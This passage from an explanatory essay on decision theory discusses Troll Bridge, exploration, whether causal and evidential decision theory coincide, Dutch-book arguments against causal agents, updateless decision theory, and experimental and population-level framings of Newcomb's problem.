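The problem also arises without a coin. An agent could instead take any action that it can prove it won't take, or any action it gives a probability below ε. With two actions, the second rule is the same as the rule against doing what one is nearly sure to do. A troll can punish an agent for following any of these rules. The post offers no replacement, and suggests that a solution may need a full account of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

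### Are these environments unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* replies that Troll Bridge is a poor argument against exploring, because a suitable troll could defeat almost any learner. Some learners explore by overestimating options they have rarely tried, and others add a bonus for the information an option would provide. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the overestimate or the bonus was the reason for crossing. Even a person could learn to avoid the bridge if the troll punished anyone who crossed because they felt like doing something unusual. The essay exempts Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration step, but its author concedes in the comments that a troll could punish this method too, by attacking whenever the learner crosses and crossing is not its top-ranked action. The essay argues that randomised trials are a basic tool for learning about causes, and that nobody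 should expect good results where the environment sabotages them.

*Functional Decision Theory* gives a similar, informal test. A problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, and not on the procedure that produced the behaviour. Troll Bridge fails this test because the same crossing yields 10 or −10 depending on why the agent crossed. Kokotajlo's forgiving partner also fails it, but calling that partner unfair doesn't help an agent that lives among people, who routinely distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. The test is also hard to make precise, because a game that punishes everyone who acts as one particular agent would depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses.

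XOR blackmail passes the test. The blackmailer cares only about whether the agent will pay, not whether the agent chose to pay deliberately or by a coin flip. When the agent gets a letter, paying gives −1 and refusing gives −2 in every kind of round, so the problem also meets Demski's definition of fairness from the work on logical inductors. Transparent Newcomb passes too, because the contents of the large box depend only on what the agent would do if that box were full.

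A stricter standard could exclude the blackmail problem on the ground that the blackmailer foresees the coin, which makes the trial invalid. But that standard would also exclude the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor foresees the coin, where exploring agents do very well. It would also excuse the exploring agent for losing 1.01 a round on a problem that an agent with a causal diagram solves easily, losing 0.02. Demski had hoped to exclude such problems as unfair, but accepts that this one breaks the assumption in a way that "does not intuitively seem unfair".

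## If the two theories agree, has the evidential agent become causal?

If nothing important can predict the random device, an agent that learns only from its exploration rounds ends up with the values that causal decision theory assigns. It could be an evidential reasoner whose explored actions are evidence only about their effects, or a causal reasoner that measures effects without a causal diagram. In the other rounds, the action is again evidence about things it doesn't cause, which an evidential agent will use and a causal agent will ignore.

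### Causal reasoning as a special case

Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT*, gives a simple argument for the evidential view. Suppose an agent has to pick left or right. Whichever it picks, it will then expect the outcomes that go with that choice. The agent is therefore choosing between two sets of expectations and should take the better one. It will never be in a position to expect the outcomes that would follow if something outside it had set its action to left, so Christiano sees no reason to consider them.

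On this view, CDT is the special case of EDT in which the action is independent of the other things the agent cares about. Most everyday choices already meet this condition, and an agent can deliberately make a choice meet it by tossing a coin. An agent that does so is therefore still using EDT.

A causal theorist can object that the agent needs causal knowledge to be sure that the coin is independent of the hidden state. An evidentialist can reply that the record is enough, since it shows whether each state is just as common whatever the coin picks.

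Christiano's *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018) considers an argument for CDT that the first post omitted, namely that EDT can involve conditioning on impossible events. Exploration avoids this by keeping every action possible. Used this way, it repairs EDT without replacing it.

Some philosophers think that people who are deliberating should regard all their acts as evidentially independent of the past, a view Schwarz discusses in *A dutch book against CDT?*. On this view, EDT recommends two-boxing even when the agent doesn't flip a coin. But someone who has watched the predictor succeed 99 times out of 100 has strong evidence against that independence.

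### Expectations that experience corrects

Demski argued in the opposite direction, that a rational causal agent's causal expectations must match its conditional expectations. According to the introduction to the series *CDT=EDT?*, Demski began examining the arguments that decision theory needs causality in mid-2017 and came to reject them all.

The 2018 argument starts from a rule about suppositions. If an agent asks what would happen if it did what it will in fact do, the answer should be what will in fact happen. An agent that is still learning cannot always meet this standard, so Demski proposes the weaker one that experience should not keep correcting the agent's expectations in the same direction.

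In the example, the agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who sees its move before replying. The agent gets 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so it always gets 0. Suppose the agent's causal model treats the payoffs as fixed in advance, with 0 for the move it is going to make and 1 for the other. If the agent gives probability p to playing heads, it values heads at 1 − p and tails at p. It therefore plays whichever move it thinks it is less likely to make, so p approaches 1/2 and it expects a payoff of 1/2 from either move.

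If the agents can also choose not to play, for a sure 1/4, the causal agent turns this down in every round because it expects 1/2 from playing, and it gets 0 each time. The evidential agent knows that whichever move it makes will pay 0, so it takes the 1/4.

Many causal decision theorists would deny that this agent follows their theory. If the opponent sees the move and then replies, the reply is an effect of the move, so ordinary CDT also expects 0 and takes the 1/4. The example is a stronger objection to CDT if the opponent forecasts the move, because the forecast is not an effect of the move. Demski blames the agent's account of what would have happened, whereas Sam Eisenstat tends to call such games unfair.

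Whether exploration corrects the mistake depends on what the opponent can foresee. If the opponent foresees even the moves chosen by the coin, every explored move gets 0 and the agent soon learns to decline. But if the opponent foresees only the settled choice, a move chosen by the coin wins half the time. An agent that relies only on exploration will then estimate the value of playing at 1/2, so it will keep playing and keep getting 0 in its settled rounds. Only the settled rounds could correct that estimate, so Demski's principle in effect requires the agent to learn from them as well.

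A second argument concerns agents that can modify themselves. Eisenstat proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent built on a logical inductor will not envy another agent's actions. One assumption is that the agent expects the same utility from choosing in general as from the action it ends up choosing. Demski notes that this holds if causal and conditional expectations are equal, but admits that it could hold in other ways.

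Attempts to repair CDT can also lead back to EDT. In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan published a recipe for turning Newcomb problems into counterexamples to CDT. Mohajeri argues in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory* that conditional CDT, an amended version of CDT, is no real alternative to EDT.

### A set of bets that a causal agent loses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* argues that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a causal agent whose causal expectations differ from its conditional ones. In the original version, the agent makes one bet as part of its action and another just afterwards. In a revised version from October 2020, the agent makes the first bet before it decides.

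Suppose the opponent in matching pennies forecasts the move with 90% accuracy, and the agent chooses each move half of the time. The agent's causal expectation for heads is 0.5, because the forecast is equally likely to be heads or tails. Its conditional expectation is 0.1. The bookmaker proceeds like this, and does the same for tails:

1. Before the game, the bookmaker offers 0.2 for whatever the agent wins by playing heads. The deal is off if the agent plays tails. Given that it plays heads, the agent expects to win 0.1, so it accepts.
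2. When the agent chooses its move, the bookmaker lets it play heads and, in the same act, buy back its winnings for 0.4. The causal value of those winnings is 0.5, so the agent buys them back.
3. The agent has received 0.2 and paid 0.4. It is 0.2 worse off than if it had made no bets, whether it wins or loses the game.

An evidential agent values the winnings at 0.1 both times, so it does not buy them back.

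One objection is that adding a bet changes the decision. In the cosmic ray case, going right is a sign of damaged circuits, but it would stop being one if a generous bet made it the best action. Demski answers by making the bets too small to change which action is best. In one version the causal agent loses only 0.9 millionths of a unit of utility, but it gets nothing in return.

The argument also assumes that accepting the first bet does not affect what the agent expects to do later. An agent that foresaw the second offer could refuse the first. Demski replies that traditional Dutch book arguments also treat the bets as independent of everything else.

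*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) avoids this problem. In its first scenario, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. She never predicts that the buyer will take both, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. A causal buyer expects at least $1.50 from that box and buys it. But the box the buyer takes holds $3 only 25% of the time, so on average the buyer receives $0.75 and loses $0.25.

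In the second scenario, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20 a day before it takes place. The causal buyer pays because it foresees that it will otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. It loses $0.20 for certain, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Estimates based only on exploration would not protect it either, unless the seller could foresee the coin. A box picked by an unforeseen coin holds $3 at least half the time on average, so the purchase would keep looking profitable by these estimates, even though it loses money whenever the buyer makes it deliberately.

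### The limit of the argument and Demski's changes of view

Demski concedes that these arguments apply only to actions that the agent keeps taking. If the agent never takes an action, no experience corrects its expectation, and any bet conditional on the action is void. For example, a causal agent that always two-boxes against a perfect predictor expects $1,000 from two-boxing and gets it. It expects $0 from one-boxing, although the conditional value is $1,000,000, and it never finds out because it never one-boxes. In XOR blackmail, too, the two kinds of agent can respond differently forever without either making a wrong forecast about the action it takes.

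The limit is gradual for rare actions, because the agent's loss is proportional to the action's probability. For agents that explore at rate ε, Demski applies the argument only to actions with probability above ε. One reason for this restriction, given by a commenter, is that the agent does not get to choose whether to add the second bet if the random device picks the action.

In January 2019, Demski gave up the view that CDT and EDT are the same theory in the cases that matter. In the betting argument, an agent loses because it values the same thing differently at different times. But an EDT agent also does this in other problems, as when it would commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer but pays once blackmailed. Demski therefore concluded in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that the argument more directly supports updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looked best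 before it observed anything. Christiano, by contrast, regards the choice between causal and evidential reasoning as separate from whether to be updateless.

The new proposal built on work by Jessica Taylor about agents that cannot tell which of several identical-looking situations they are in, such as a real choice and a predictor's simulation of it. One rule for assigning probabilities to these situations, the self-indication assumption, gives more probability to possible worlds that contain more of them. With this rule, CDT can follow an updateless agent's policies. In Newcomb's problem with one perfect simulation, suppose the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, and cares about the real chooser's money. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is the real chooser, so CDT favours one-boxing by $499,500 on average. Oesterheld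 found a similar result for EDT with a different rule, the self-sampling assumption.

Demski first described the three theories as equal, then accepted a correction from Wei Dai, who had proposed UDT. The theories differ in how well they coordinate an agent's choices across situations. In a commenter's example, a forgetful driver passes two identical exits. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and never leaving is worth 2. A driver whose policy is always to leave knows that any exit they reach must be the first. Driving on once would lead to the second exit, where the driver would leave and get 0. CDT therefore gives the driver no reason to change, although never leaving is worth twice as much.

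Demski later withdrew support for this direction too, but stood by most of the individual observations. By 2021 Demski again held that causal and conditional expectations should be equal, but only in situations that actually arise, so they could differ inside a hypothetical argument. In Troll Bridge, for instance, supposing a proof that crossing is bad would lower the conditional expectation of crossing but not necessarily the causal one. The agent might then cross for a good reason, and the proof would fail.

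Demski had not worked out how an agent could learn such expectations, and Newcomb's problem shows why this is hard. Suppose the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the transparent box holds 1, and the predictor is perfect. One hypothesis is that the contents are independent of the choice, so two-boxing always pays 1 more. The other is that one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 1. If the agent one-boxes and gets 10, that result was more likely under the second hypothesis. But someone who believes the first concludes that the box was full and that two-boxing would have paid 11. No later observation can refute this, so anyone who bet that two-boxing would have paid 1 loses. Ordinary conditional bets, which are refunded if the agent does not two-box, avoid this problem but bring back the faulty proof in Troll Bridge.

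### Which experiment measures what a choice achieves?

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes that decision theorists should study what choices cause by means of experiments, mostly imaginary ones, and not by deriving theories from axioms. An experiment varies one thing, the independent variable, and observes what happens to another. For Greene, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which thing to vary. The results correspond closely to what different learners estimate:

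| What the experiment varies | What happens to the prediction | Which choice does better | Similar method of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the act | the experimenter holds it fixed | two-boxing | exploration-only estimates, if the predictor cannot foresee the coin |
| the act | it varies with the act as usual | one-boxing | all-rounds estimates |
| the decision theory | it responds to the theory | one-boxing | trying out whole policies |

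The second experiment measures a correlation, and Greene thinks this will not trouble evidentialists because they do not base decisions on causes. The third is a causal experiment that favours one-boxing, so someone who cares only about causes can still take one box. Greene prefers theories that do well in this kind of test, and notes that EDT fails it when both boxes are transparent.

This explains why an exploring agent can look causal, but it does not settle the philosophical dispute, because randomising acts is the right experiment only if acts are the right thing to vary. Greene's experiments also rely on the problem's description for how the predictor responds. A learner has to discover this, which it cannot do by varying only its acts.

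### Comparing the theories by average payoff

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the third experiment precise. An official can make a whole population follow one decision theory, and the best theory is the one that would give the highest average utility. In Newcomb's problem, let x be the amount in the transparent box and z the amount that the opaque box may hold. Under CDT everyone two-boxes and gains x. But imposing CDT instead of EDT may also raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. If that probability rises by Δ, the average person loses zΔ, so CDT does better only if Δ is less than x/z.

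With the usual amounts, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor looks only at people's age and education, which the official's intervention doesn't change, Δ is 0 and CDT wins. If the prediction depends entirely on the theory people follow, Δ is 1 and EDT wins. Both results fit the earlier finding that a learner that tries out whole policies one-boxes only if the predictor responds to the policy.

A theory that randomises can beat both. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs of 5 and 10, if a policy that two-boxes with probability p leads the predictor to expect two-boxing with probability p², the average payoff is 5p + 10 × (1 − p²). This is highest at p = 0.25, where the policy earns 10.625, compared with 10 for always one-boxing and 5 for always two-boxing.

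Sjölander also proves that if a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends, and people's beliefs are correct, CDT does at least as well as EDT. The distinction disappears when everything relevant about a single person is known, because an act then has the same result for that person whether they choose it or someone imposes it.

Neal reaches a verdict more favourable to CDT by asking how the predictor works, and supports it with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone and fills all the opaque boxes if most people in the population one-box. Participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. Someone who considers themselves typical will think there is an 80% chance that their choice matches the majority's. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But everyone's opaque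 box has the same contents, so in any population each two-boxer leaves with exactly $1,000 more than each one-boxer.

The usual claim that one-boxers end up richer is true here on average across many populations, but false within each one. A learner would favour one-boxing if it pooled records from many populations, and two-boxing if it used only its own population's. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that such comparisons prove much, because for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other. The paper describes a problem with a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

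Neal's discussion of randomised choices suggests another reading of the agreement between the theories. Suppose half of the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2, and the predictor can always tell which group a participant is in. Its best guess is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the box is full whatever their random device picks, so EDT recommends two-boxing. Neal points out that this breaks a condition of Newcomb's problem, that the choice should remain evidence about the prediction whatever else the participant knows. On this reading, the evidential agent reasons as before, but randomising has put it in a different problem, where the two theories agree.
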